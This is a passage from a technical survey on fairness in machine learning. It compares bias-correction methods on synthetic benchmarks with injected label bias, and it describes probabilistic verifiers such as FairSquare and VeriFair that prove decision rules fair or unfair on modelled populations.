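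| Massaging | 0.046 / 83.0% | 0.009 / 81.6% | 0.095 / 77.8% | 0.082 / 71.8% | 0.003 / 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.111 / 84.2% | 0.140 / 84.0% | 0.260 / 80.2% | 0.479 / 71.0% | 0.473 / 69.0% |
| Preferential sampling | −0.006 / 82.2% | −0.034 / 81.2% | 0.044 / 79.4% | 0.142 / 75.6% | 0.416 / 67.3% |
| Data repair, level 0.75 | 0.039 / 80.5% | 0.034 / 80.1% | 0.031 / 79.6% | 0.034 / 79.5% | 0.576 / 72.8% |

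| Dutch census | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex removed only | 0.322 / 83.2% | 0.358 / 83.1% | 0.393 / 82.7% | 0.479 / 80.5% | 0.677 / 72.9% |
| Massaging | 0.101 / 79.1% | 0.013 / 76.8% | −0.052 / 74.8% | −0.119 / 72.1% | −0.182 / 69.3% |
| Reweighting | 0.153 / 81.8% | 0.154 / 81.8% | 0.150 / 81.6% | 0.157 / 81.6% | 0.483 / 72.0% |
| Preferential sampling | 0.066 / 79.0% | 0.018 / 77.4% | −0.029 / 76.0% | −0.062 / 74.9% | Did not run |
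| Data repair, level 0.75 | 0.161 / 81.5% | 0.154 / 81.4% | 0.150 / 81.1% | 0.143 / 79.8% | 0.212 / 61.9% |

Removing the sex attribute did not protect women in either dataset. When the edit covered all women in the Dutch data, the outcome gap in the training records rose from 0.30 at β = 0 to 0.54 at β = 0.75. The gap in the trees' decisions rose more slowly, from 0.322 to 0.479, as one would expect when the trees have information about sex only through proxies.

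The Adult baseline is harder to explain. Its decision gap of 0.602 means the trees predicted a high income for at least 60% of the men, although only about 31% of the men in the file have one. About 61% of the men are husbands, so the trees probably predicted a high income for nearly every husband and almost no women. But the edit that Cardoso and colleagues describe lowers wives' incomes and leaves husbands' records unchanged, so it should not change the trees' predictions for husbands.

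The training files may therefore have differed from the description. Elsewhere in the paper, Cardoso and colleagues say only that they increased the influence of "relationship" on income, which could mean that husbands' chances rose as well. One of the Zafar classifiers, trained on files made the same way, had a false positive difference of 0.479 at a β of 1, almost the same as the trees' 0.480, which suggests that the cause is in the files and not in the tree program. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports the outcome gaps, the Adult columns are best read as a ranking from weaker to stronger bias, not as results for exact values of β.

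With reweighting, the decision gap on the Dutch data stays at about 0.15 up to a β of 0.75, while on Adult it grows with β. A likely reason for the stable Dutch gap is that the edit removes favourable outcomes from women at random, so the women who keep theirs are still typical of those who had one originally, and giving them more weight restores most of the lost information. On Adult, the edit works through one relationship category, but the weights only balance men against women as a whole, so giving more weight to single women with high incomes does not correct the records of wives.

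At a β of 1, no woman covered by the edit has a favourable outcome. If that is every woman in the Dutch training file, reweighting has no women with favourable outcomes to give weight to, and preferential sampling has none to duplicate. The decision gap after reweighting jumps to 0.483, and neither sampling method produced a result. Massaging still runs because it creates new favourable labels. Cardoso and colleagues include this level only as a bound and doubt that its results mean much. In the real Dutch file, a third of the women have a prestigious occupation, so a method that fails only at a β of 1 fails on data that no employer or lender is likely to have.

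### Accuracy against unedited labels

This benchmark measures accuracy against the outcomes people had before the edit. A tree that faithfully reproduces its training labels therefore becomes less accurate as β rises, and a method that undoes the edit can both reduce the gap and improve accuracy. On Adult at a β of 0.5, preferential sampling lowered the decision gap from 0.581 to 0.044 and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.4%. Cardoso and colleagues had expected the uncorrected trees to set an upper limit on accuracy, and they highlight the exceptions, which are unsurprising because the test labels are unedited.

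The unedited labels also contain discrimination, though. Adult has an outcome gap of 0.19, so a tree that got every test label right would have the same decision gap. To bring that gap to zero, a tree has to be wrong about at least 6% of people, for example by predicting a high income for some women who don't have one. A method therefore scores better on the benchmark when it removes the bias that the experimenters added, but worse when it also removes the bias that was already there.

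Massaging removes both the original gap between men and women and the gap added by the edit. In the Dutch data at a β of 0.5, assuming groups of equal size and an edit that covers all women, the edit lowers the women's favourable rate from 33% to 16%, and the men's stays at 63%. Massaging then moves both rates to 39%, which gives women more favourable labels than they had originally and removes more than a third of the men's. These changes probably account for much of the drop in accuracy to 74.8%. They don't explain why the decision gap turns negative, meaning that the trees favour women. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that forcing favourable labels on one group and unfavourable ones on the other may be responsible.

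*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) is a newer method in which the user describes with a small Bayesian network how the recorded labels became biased. In the paper's loan example, the lender wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay, which is the β edit with a β of 0.1. During training, the program passes the classifier's predictions through this network and compares the result with the biased labels, so the classifier learns to predict the unbiased ones. Adriaensen and colleagues report better fairness and better accuracy on unbiased labels than other methods.

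However, the user has to supply the 10%, either from knowledge of the lender or from a sample of people with both kinds of label. If the program has to learn this number together with the classifier, several combinations of the two fit the data equally well. An edited network provides both labels for every record, but a bank usually has only one for each person.

### The flat result on COMPAS

For COMPAS, Cardoso and colleagues used data on 6,150 Black and white defendants and varied the influence of race on the outcome. With race removed from the training data, the decision gap stayed near 0.12 and accuracy stayed at about 88% at every β. They do not explain why the trees changed so little.

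One possible reason, which is an inference and not a reported finding, is that the edit could affect the trees only through weak proxies for race. If age, charge and criminal record are poor predictors of race, a tree without the race column can't distinguish the defendants whose outcomes the edit made worse from the others.

Weak proxies do not explain why accuracy also stayed constant. Cutting one group's favourable outcomes makes such outcomes rarer overall, so a tree without race as an input should start predicting unfavourable outcomes for everyone. This might not happen immediately, because a leaf's prediction changes only when its majority outcome changes. Suppose 90% of the defendants in a leaf have the favourable outcome and half of them are Black. A β of 0.5 lowers the favourable share to 67.5%, and the tree still predicts the favourable outcome. A β of 1 lowers it to 45%, and the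 prediction should flip. The published results show no such change.

The massaging results suggest that the edit altered few labels in the COMPAS data. Massaging swaps labels in proportion to the outcome gap in the training file, so a large increase in that gap should have a visible effect. On the Dutch data with massaging, the decision gap went from 0.101 to −0.182 as β rose, and accuracy fell by ten points. On COMPAS, the gap went only from 0.095 to 0.057, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The network may have given race little or no direct role in the outcome, which can easily happen with a file of this size.

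The 88% accuracy is also suspicious, because it is unusually high for predicting rearrest. The Zafar classifiers reached only about 63% on the same task. Perhaps the trees relied at every β on an attribute that nearly reveals the outcome. This would fit the finding that data repair had no effect on the COMPAS gap at any level, even without added bias. Whatever the cause, the flat line is not evidence that decision trees resist racial bias in training data.

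### Generators that separate the sources of bias

Generators with handwritten equations can separate sources of discrimination that the β edit combines. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, published the forerunner of Bias on Demand, the generator described earlier. With $D=1$ for members of the disadvantaged group, its core is

$$R = -h_R D + \text{noise}, \qquad T = aR - qQ - h_Y D + \text{noise}$$

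where $R$ stands for resources such as skill or wealth, $Q$ for another attribute such as neighbourhood, and $T$ for a hidden score. The outcome is favourable if $T$ is above a cut-off. The settings $h_R$ and $h_Y$ produce historical bias, meaning that the group really has fewer resources or really does worse with equal resources. Measurement bias comes from replacing $R$ or $T$ with a recorded version that is too low for the group:

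$$\tilde{R} = R - m_R D + \text{noise}, \qquad \tilde{T} = T - m_Y D + \text{noise}$$

Castelnovo and colleagues generated 25 datasets with different combinations of bias. They trained three versions of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each dataset: one with all attributes, one without the protected attribute, and one with its outputs adjusted so that both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The table gives accuracy and the size of the decision gap for five of the datasets. For the last one, the models were tested on the true outcomes.

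| Source of bias | All attributes | Protected attribute removed | Rates equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% / 0.001 | 86.4% / 0.001 | 86.4% / 0.000 |
| Fewer actual resources | 86.7% / 0.126 | 86.6% / 0.129 | 85.5% / 0.000 |
| Worse actual outcomes with equal resources | 86.5% / 0.112 | 85.5% / 0.001 | 85.5% / 0.000 |
| Resources recorded too low | 81.2% / 0.008 | 81.1% / 0.074 | 81.2% / 0.005 |
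| Outcomes recorded too low | 83.3% / 0.112 | 84.5% / 0.001 | 84.3% / 0.000 |

Removing the protected attribute makes no difference in the second row, closes the gap in the third and creates one in the fourth. When the data understate a group's resources, a classifier trained with the protected attribute learns to correct for the error, while one trained without it treats the low figures as accurate. A benchmark that varies bias through a single parameter cannot reveal these different effects.

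The last row is the closest match to the experiment of Cardoso and colleagues, because the training labels are biased and the test labels aren't. Reducing the gap also improves accuracy here. Removing the protected attribute is enough in this row only because resources don't depend on the group, so the data contain no proxies, unlike the Adult and Dutch census data. Castelnovo and colleagues did not average over repeated simulations, which they leave to later work, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

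Baumann and colleagues confirmed the result in the fourth row using Bias on Demand. They also found that adjusting a finished model's scores can reduce several types of bias, sometimes without reducing accuracy, unless the recorded outcome is biased. This exception seems to conflict with the last row, where equalising favourable rates worked well. The choice of measure may explain the difference, because equalising error rates compares decisions with labels that are wrong, while equalising favourable rates does not use the labels. Of the criteria they tried, equalising favourable rates often reduced accuracy the most.

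Because these equations were not learned from records, the results show how each kind of bias affects a classifier, but not which kind is in a particular bank's records. If women in those records have worse outcomes than men, they may have fewer resources, they may have worse outcomes even with equal resources, or their outcomes may have been recorded as worse than they were. The right correction depends on which of these is the cause.

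### Testing advice on neighbouring datasets

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask whether common advice, such as leaving out the protected attribute, still works when the dataset differs slightly from the one that supports the advice. They vary the structure of the data but do not set the size of the outcome gap.

Monjezi and colleagues start from six real datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and a heart disease dataset with only 297 patients. Three discovery algorithms (PC, GES and one they call SIMY) propose a graph for each dataset, usually with some links left undirected. For Adult, GES leaves two links undirected, one of them between gender and occupation, which gives up to four fully directed graphs. For each fully directed graph, they fit equations to the real records and draw 1,000 sets of plausible weights. They then generate records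 and keep those that lie close enough to clusters of real ones. Finally, a search algorithm looks for two generated datasets on which the same piece of advice has opposite effects.

They measure the difference in false negative rates between groups, which they call "equal opportunity difference". On the original Adult file, leaving out sex reduced this difference by 0.09. The search found one generated version of Adult where leaving out sex reduced the difference by 0.13 and another where doing so increased it by 0.09, with F1 scores (a measure of predictive quality) within 0.01 of each other.

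They also tested two corrections that adjust a trained classifier, using five files and three types of classifier on each. The Threshold Optimizer, which gives each group its own cut-off, was robust in 5 of the 15 cases. Calibrated Equalized Odds, which evens out error rates while trying to keep scores meaningful as probabilities, was robust in 2. With logistic regression, the Threshold Optimizer reduced the difference by 0.10 on one version of Adult and increased it by 0.27 on another.

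These counts come from a search for counterexamples, so they show that a failure exists in a nearby dataset, not how often a user would meet one. It is also unclear how near the datasets are to each other. With full probability tables, Markov-equivalent graphs would generate the same records. Monjezi and colleagues instead use simple equations, such as a Poisson distribution for age, and these can fit better with an arrow in one direction than in the other. Some of the differences between their datasets therefore probably come from poorly fitting equations rather than different theories of how gender affects work.

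The filter only partly protects against this. For Adult, an average of 46% of the records from the GES graphs passed it, and 13% of those from the worst graph. It checks whether each record resembles real people, but a file of plausible records can still have the wrong outcome gap. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations may be too simple and that they assume no hidden common causes.

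### Fairness methods on private synthetic data

A July 2026 benchmark covers more methods and reports averages. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight corrective methods on differentially private synthetic data. They used Adult, COMPAS, Utah census records and 30,000 records from Bias on Demand. For each dataset, they generated synthetic training data with AIM, one of the private generators mentioned earlier, at 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20. They trained three types of classifier, repeated everything with 20 random seeds and tested on held-out original records.

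The methods fall into three groups by when they act. Some, such as reweighting and data repair, change the training data. Others add a fairness constraint to the training, and the rest adjust a finished classifier's decisions. In the third group, reject option classification changes decisions for people near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group, while equalized odds post-processing changes decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to make the groups' error rates match.

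Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared each corrected classifier with an uncorrected one trained on the same synthetic data:

| Measure | Average change in its size | Comparisons in which correction helped |
|---|---|---|
| Decision gap | −0.088 | 74.4% |
| False negative difference | −0.119 | 72.6% |
| Difference in accuracy between groups | +0.020 | 40.0% |

To compare the three groups of methods, they combined predictive quality $U$ (accuracy or F1) and a fairness gap $m$ into one score, where lower is better:

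$$\sqrt{0.5\,(1-U)^2 + 0.5\,m^2}$$

Adjusting finished decisions beat changing the data in 72.8% of comparisons and beat constrained training in 79.2%. The average advantage over changing the data was 0.020. For a classifier with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10, this is equivalent to roughly three percentage points of accuracy. Each comparison used the best method from each group, chosen after seeing the test results, so a user who has to pick one method in advance should expect a smaller advantage.

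In the main experiment, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the adjusting methods on real records, which gave those methods an advantage. When they tuned them on private synthetic records instead, the same methods still did best, although the noise mattered more at an ε below 1. Both leading methods need to know each applicant's group when the decision is made, so a bank that doesn't collect race can't use them, and treating two otherwise identical applicants differently by sex may itself be unlawful.

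### Whether the ranking of methods holds

In the experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, the method with the smallest decision gap on Adult depends on β. In the table above, it is preferential sampling at β = 0, massaging at 0.25, data repair at 0.5 and 0.75, and massaging again at 1. At moderate β, massaging and preferential sampling reduce the gap more than reweighting does in all three files, and usually lose more accuracy.

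Which method does better can also depend on whether the aim is equal favourable rates or equal error rates. On Adult at a β of 0.25, massaging leaves a decision gap of only 0.009, but it misses high earners far more often among men than among women, with a false negative difference of −0.269. Reweighting leaves a larger decision gap of 0.140, but a false negative difference of only 0.012.

The Zafar classifiers also make the ranking harder to interpret. On Adult at a β of 0.5, the version that protects accuracy had a decision gap of 0.181 and an accuracy of 82.1%, both far better than the uncorrected trees achieved. But Cardoso and colleagues do not report results for the same type of classifier without a fairness constraint, so the improvement could come from the constraint or from not using a decision tree.

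Reweighting is the most consistent method across studies. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that it reliably reduces the decision gap, does less for error rates and lowers accuracy somewhat. Data repair, which did well on Adult for Cardoso and colleagues, had almost no effect in the newer benchmark. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to their uniform preparation of the data, which did not meet the method's requirements. Testing data repair on only one of these set-ups would have given a misleading picture of how dependable it is.

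The choice of generator also affects the results. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced AIM with MST, adjusting decisions after the model had made them still gave the best balance, but predictive quality stayed well below what the same methods achieve on real data, even with very little privacy noise. On six datasets from Bias on Demand with different kinds of bias, reject option classification consistently reduced the gaps, often to nearly zero, while the results for reweighting depended on the kind of bias and the classifier. Angelozzi and Arcolezi chose settings that produce large gaps, so these datasets vary the kind of bias but do not vary its strength in small steps.

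The good average results for adjusting finished decisions are consistent with the failures that Monjezi and colleagues found, because a method can help in three cases out of four and still have a counterexample close to most datasets. Cardoso and colleagues tested none of these methods, so it is unclear how they would perform in a similar benchmark. Angelozzi and Arcolezi measure accuracy on labels that contain whatever bias the dataset has, so a method loses accuracy when it departs from biased outcomes. If the methods were trained on edited data and tested against the original labels, some of those departures would count as correct.

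## Proofs that a fixed decision rule is fair or unfair on a modelled population

A tester who runs a bank's finished decision rule on records drawn from a Bayesian network gets approval rates that contain some chance error. The tester can also do without sampling. The network gives the probability of every possible applicant and the rule determines which of them it approves, so each group's approval rate is a fixed number:

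$$P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid g) = \sum_{x:\ \text{rule approves } x} P(x \mid g)$$

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the sum has at most about a million terms, which a computer can add up, but with 40 it can have about a trillion. If attributes such as income can take any value, the sum becomes an integral that often has no exact formula. A verifier therefore calculates a lower and an upper limit for each rate and narrows them until they show whether the rule is fair.

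Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, take this approach from program verification, where engineers prove, for example, that a piece of software never divides by zero. The decision rule is the program under test. The Bayesian network, or any other program that generates applicants, is the population model. The property to prove is that the ratio of favourable rates exceeds a chosen limit:

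$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid g)}{P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid \bar{g})} > 1-\epsilon$$

In this literature, a rule is called "fair" if the ratio is above the limit and "unfair" otherwise. A rule that strongly favours the protected group therefore also counts as fair, unless the tester adds an upper limit.

### A hiring rule that never sees ethnicity

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, illustrate the method with an invented employer. The employer's program takes an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where 1 is the best. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose experience minus college rank is greater than −5. In the population model, experience averages 10 years with a standard deviation of 5. College rank averages 25 for the majority and 30 for a minority that makes up 16% of applicants, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups.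 The required ratio is 0.9.

The FairSquare tool treats each applicant as a point on a plot of rank against experience, and searches for rectangles in which the program hires everyone. One such rectangle contains applicants with a rank between 5 and 15 and more than 10 years of experience. The model draws rank and experience independently within each group, so the probability of this rectangle is the probability of its rank range times the probability of its experience range. For the majority, that is 0.136 × 0.5, or 6.8%, so the majority's hiring rate is at least 6.8%. Adding everyone from a top-five college, and those with a rank between 15 and 20 and more than 15 years of experience, raises the lower bound to 11.4%.

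Rectangles in which the program refuses everyone give the upper limit. Three of them are enough to show that it hires at most 27.5% of the majority:

- rank above 15 and less than 10 years of experience
- rank above 20 and 10 to 15 years
- rank above 25 and 15 to 20 years

The same three rectangles show that the minority's rate is at most 15.2%. The ratio could still be as high as 15.2/11.4, or 1.33, so the tool has to add more rectangles. The boundary between hiring and refusing is a slanted line, so no finite number of rectangles can fill the region beside it exactly, but adding more keeps tightening the limits. In the published run, the upper limit for the ratio eventually falls below 0.9, which proves the program unfair.

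Albarghouthi and colleagues then repair the program by multiplying experience by five before subtracting college rank, and FairSquare proves the new version fair. The paper plots only the limits, but the rates follow from its distributions:

| Hiring program | Majority hired | Minority hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.48 |
| Experience multiplied by five | 86.8% | 82.4% | 0.95 |
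| Same, with a higher threshold that keeps the original number of hires | 17.8% | 12.7% | 0.71 |

The repaired program passes largely because it hires almost everyone. An employer with a fixed number of jobs would have to raise the threshold again, and the program would then fail (see the last row, which is not in the paper). College rank still puts the minority at a disadvantage, although a smaller one than before.

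FairSquare finds rectangles with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The hard part is finding good rectangles, because an unguided solver may keep returning ones that are tiny or in areas with hardly any applicants. FairSquare therefore stretches each rectangle as far as possible and uses a rough step-shaped copy of each distribution to direct the search to areas where applicants are common. In one test on two programs, the limits were still useless after 30 rounds without either technique.

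### Thirteen programs trained on income data

The published paper, *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), applies the tool to thirteen programs that predict high incomes in the Adult census data. Eleven are unmodified outputs of standard training software: four decision trees, four support vector machines (which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold) and three very small neural networks. The other two are versions of these adjusted in favour of women. The required ratio between women and men was 0.85.

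Albarghouthi and colleagues tested each program on three population models, also fitted to Adult. One draws every attribute independently. Another is a simple Bayesian network, and the last is the same network with the constraint that nobody can have more years of education than years of age. With a time limit of 900 seconds for each stage of the calculation, FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems:

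| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

All six programs that were unfair on the first network had passed on the model with independent attributes. That model contains no proxies, so any program that ignores sex must pass. None of the decision trees uses sex, yet three of them failed on the network.

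The three programs that passed on the network without an adjustment for women were less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 75% of the time. They were a decision tree with an accuracy of 71% on the training data and two neural networks with 65% and 67%. The six programs that failed had accuracies between 79% and 82%. The two programs with an adjustment for women also passed, but the adjustment lowered their accuracy by one and three percentage points.

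Both the preprint and the published version of the FairSquare paper report conflicting results for the largest decision tree, DT44, on the first network. The results table lists the tree as proved unfair, but the text gives it as an example of an unsolved case, with a ratio between 0.70 and 0.88 when time ran out. The solved problems add up to 32 only if DT44 is counted. When another group reran FairSquare in 2019, the tool proved the tree unfair in 353 seconds, so the text is probably left over from an earlier draft.

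### Sampling until a chosen error probability is met

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, a tool that draws applicants from the population model and runs the decision rule on them. VeriFair calculates an interval for each group's rate of favourable decisions, and stops when the intervals put the ratio of these rates clearly on one side of the fairness limit. It guarantees that the probability of a wrong answer is no higher than a level the user chooses in advance.

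A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows why that probability can be extremely small. If $\hat{p}$ is the favourable rate among $n$ sampled people and $p$ is the true rate in the model, then

$$P(|\hat{p}-p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

To estimate a rate to within one percentage point with a 5% chance of error, the tester needs about 18,400 records. Reducing that chance to one in ten billion requires about 118,600 records, 6.4 times as many. Halving the margin $t$ requires four times as many records.

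This inequality assumes that the tester fixes $n$ beforehand. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first clear answer gets many chances to be wrong. VeriFair uses a version with slightly wider intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so it can stop at any time.

With an error probability of one in ten billion, VeriFair solved all 39 problems and was faster than FairSquare on 30 of them. It found all 13 programs fair when the attributes were independent, and seven of the 13 unfair on each Bayesian network. The slowest problem took 190 seconds and 2.5 million draws, but only 0.58 seconds after Bastani and colleagues translated it from Python into C++.

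VeriFair only needs to run the decision rule, whereas FairSquare needs its code. VeriFair therefore suits very large programs and programs whose supplier keeps the code secret. Bastani and colleagues used it on neural networks that recognise and generate sketches, with about 16 million parameters in total, and got an answer in about ten minutes. In some of the income problems, FairSquare could not handle a network with only two hidden units.

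VeriFair samples from the whole population and discards people outside the group it is measuring, so a group that is 1% of the population requires about a hundred draws per usable record. It also becomes very slow when the ratio is close to the limit. In the sketch experiment, where the ratio was about 0.59, the calculation took 84 hours with a limit of 0.60 and had not finished after 96 hours with a limit of 0.59. FairSquare has the same difficulty, because its bounds also have to separate two nearly equal numbers.

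### Verifiers for learned networks and larger rules

Ghosh, Basu and Meel developed verifiers that also calculate with probabilities instead of relying on a particular test file. *Justicia* (2021) expresses the problem as a logical formula with random variables and derives a bound on the error from using a finite sample. In *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (2022), they criticised existing verifiers, including their own, for mostly ignoring how the unprotected attributes depend on one another. Their new tool, FVGM, uses a Bayesian network as its population model.

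FVGM handles linear rules, which add up weighted attributes and approve anyone whose total reaches a threshold. In their small example, every attribute is 0 or 1, and the rule approves an applicant if

$$P + Q + R - S \ge 2$$

$P$ is the protected attribute, and $Q$, $R$ and $S$ equal 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The rule approves an applicant with $P=1$ if $Q + R - S \geq 1$. If $Q=1$, the applicant is approved unless $R=0$ and $S=1$, so the probability of approval is 0.85. If $Q=0$, approval requires $R=1$ and $S=0$, which has probability 0.35. The approval rate for applicants with $P=1$ is therefore 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. For applicants with $P=0$ it is 0.14.

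These figures treat $Q$ as independent of $P$. When Ghosh and colleagues add a network in which $Q$ is more common among people with $P=1$, the rates become 0.65 and 0.11. The decision gap grows from 0.41 to 0.54 although the rule hasn't changed, so a verifier that ignored this dependence would get the wrong gap even if its calculation were exact.

FVGM stays fast by going through the attributes one at a time and tracking how many points an applicant still needs. Different combinations of values often leave the same number of points, so it does the rest of the calculation only once for each number. It also searches for the most and least favoured groups defined by several protected attributes, such as race and sex together.

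Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, verify neural networks with the same certainty as FairSquare, but faster, because they replace its slow solver with simple arithmetic. Their tool takes a box of possible applicants, for instance everyone aged 30 to 40 with 10 to 12 years of education, and calculates a range guaranteed to contain the network's score for all of them. If the whole range is above the approval threshold, the tool adds the box's probability to the approval rate, and if the whole range is below, to the refusal rate. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

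On FairSquare's own neural networks, Boetius and colleagues' tool solved four problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, its median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder set of problems from American Community Survey data on income, with a Bayesian network as the population model and one to eight attributes. Their tool solved seven of the eight within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. Real credit rules often use far more than eight attributes, so testers would probably still have to rely on sampling for them.

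### How much depends on the population model

A proof from any of these tools establishes what the rule does to the modelled population. It provides no evidence that the model resembles real applicants. One of FairSquare's support vector machines, SVM4, shows how far the two can differ. The preprint prints the code of its adjusted version, and the weights on age and capital losses are so small that the program in effect predicts a high income for anyone with capital gains above about $3,840. The adjustment roughly halves this threshold for women. The preprint also gives the distributions in the first Bayesian network, from which the shares above the threshold follow:

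| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM4 | 25% | 38% | 0.66 |
| SVM4 with the adjustment for women | 39% | 38% | 1.03 |

These figures agree with FairSquare's verdicts of unfair and fair, but the modelled population could not exist. The network draws capital gains from a bell curve with an average of $568 for women and $1,329 for men, which gives about 44% of the modelled people negative gains. The Adult dataset records losses separately, so no real gain is negative. Without negative gains, at most 15% of women could have gains above $3,840, because a larger share would push their average above $568. In the model, 25% do. The real ratio for this program could be higher or lower than 0.66, and the proof doesn't show which.

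The network also omits occupation and relationship, and its men and women have almost the same average age and education. In practice, therefore, a program can be found unfair on this network only if it uses sex directly or uses capital gains. A rule that disadvantages women through their occupations could not run on it, because the network doesn't generate occupations. Networks learned from more attributes can have a similar gap if the search for arrows drops a weak link, as described earlier.

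How accurate a model has to be depends on the rule. Suppose that, within each group, the modelled probability of every possible set of applicants is within $\tau$ of the real one. Each approval rate is then wrong by at most $\tau$, and

$$\text{real ratio} \ge \frac{P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid g) - \tau}{P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid \bar{g}) + \tau}$$

where the probabilities on the right come from the model. Take a lender that approves 22% of women and 24% of men in the model, a ratio of 0.92. If $\tau$ is 0.02, the real ratio could be as low as 0.20/0.26, or 0.77, so a proof that it exceeds 0.85 would not carry over to real applicants. For the repaired hiring program, which hires more than 80% of both groups, the same error could lower the ratio only from 0.95 to 0.90. Proofs about selective rules, which approve few people, therefore need the most accurate models.

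Errors of this size matter far more than the difference between FairSquare's certainty and VeriFair's one chance in ten billion of being wrong. A tester with limited time would do better to improve the population model than to turn VeriFair's answer into a strict proof. Fitting the model to different records from those used to train the rule would also help, though FairSquare's experiments did not do this. If a bank's file contains too few women in well-paid jobs, a rule and a population model both built from that file will share the error, and the test can't reveal it.

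Boetius and colleagues also mention verifiers that need no population model, because they prove only that changing the protected attribute never changes a result. The hiring program that used college rank would pass this check, as would the earlier lender that approves every salaried applicant.

### An official population model

If the organisation being tested chooses the population model, it can choose one with independent attributes, on which any rule that ignores the protected attribute passes. To prevent this, Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a government agency publish a population model, based for example on census data. Any organisation that uses an algorithm for important decisions such as hiring would have to measure the algorithm's fairness on that model. *FairSquare* (2017) repeats the idea, with organisations certifying their procedures against models issued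 by governing bodies.

An official model would make lenders' results comparable. If two lenders had ratios of 0.80 and 0.90 on the same population, the difference would come from their rules, whereas today it may come from their test data. A lender that is not allowed to collect race could still test its rule, since the agency's model would supply race along with the other attributes. Outsiders could inspect the model and criticise its arrows. Anyone with the rule and the model could also check a lender's result, because FairSquare's rectangles serve as a certificate. They would confirm that the rule treats everyone in each rectangle alike and add up the probabilities, which is easier than finding the rectangles.

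The main difficulty is that applicants are not a random sample of the population. Albarghouthi and colleagues note that a mortgage program may be fair for one set of applicants and unfair for another. Suppose the official model gives 60% of men and 30% of women a salaried job, and a lender approves everyone who has one. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.50, and the lender fails. But if people without salaried jobs seldom apply, 90% of the men and 85% of the women who do apply might be salaried, for a ratio of 0.94. The relevant ratio depends on whether the regulator cares only about the people who apply or also about those whom the lender's requirements discourage. A regulator could ask for both, but the lender would then need a model of its own applicants, and the question of who builds it would arise again.

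A census also lacks much of what decision rules use, such as repayment histories or hiring test scores. The agency would have to add these from other files, which may not record race. If they don't, it would need an assumption like the one in the earlier example of the bank without a race column, that savings are independent of race among people in the same occupation. Such an assumption can cause a test to miss a gap. If the model were official, a lender could also improve its official ratio by moving weight from occupation to savings, without treating real applicants any more equally.

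Publishing the model can lead to this kind of adjustment even when nobody intends to cheat. A developer who tries fifty versions of a rule and keeps the most accurate one that passes will tend to select a rule that benefits from the model's errors. The agency could keep a second model secret for spot checks, but the proposal would then lose some of the transparency that makes it attractive. The agency would also have to update the model as the population changes, and a rule with a ratio just above the limit could then fail even though its owner had not changed it.

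## Comparisons of fairness measurements on synthetic and real records

A proof about a modelled population is of little use to a bank if the model is wrong. A tester who has some complete real records can check the model by running the same decision rule on the synthetic records and on real records not used to fit the generator, then comparing the decision gaps, ratios of favourable rates or error differences. In the comparisons published since 2023, some synthetic records match the real figure almost exactly, while others show almost none of the real gap.

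### Synthetic records for groups too small to test

Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for synthetic test data in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, because small groups have too few real records to measure accuracy precisely. If a test file contains only 20 older Black women and a classifier is right about 80% of such people, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points. They trained CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, on the whole test file, then tested the classifier on many synthetic records for the small group. They checked the estimates from the synthetic records and the small real test set against a much larger set of real records they had held back. For groups defined by two attributes at once, estimates from the synthetic records had an average error of 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for the small real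 test set.

The method works because the generator uses patterns from the rest of the file when it models a small group. This reduces chance error but tends to make the group look more like everyone else than it really is. That can be acceptable when the aim is to estimate accuracy within one group. A fairness test, however, subtracts one group's figure from another's, so an error that pulls the two figures together consistently shrinks the measured gap. Van Breugel's team also trained several generators and used the spread of their results as a margin of error, but that spread can understate the error if all the generators use patterns from other groups in the same way.

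### Rebuilding complete records from two files

Ramineni and colleagues later applied synthetic test data to the harder problem of a bank whose data has no race column. They started from complete files, so they knew the right answer, and held back 30% of each as a real test set. They split the columns of the rest into an internal table, like one a bank might hold, and an external table with the protected attributes and other personal details. The two tables shared one column, which was relationship (spouse or not) or marital status (married or not) for Adult, the general or violent risk score for COMPAS, and property or housing for German Credit.

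Let $S$ be the protected attribute, $O$ the shared attribute, and $X$ everything else in the internal table, including the outcome. Ramineni and colleagues rebuilt complete records in three ways:

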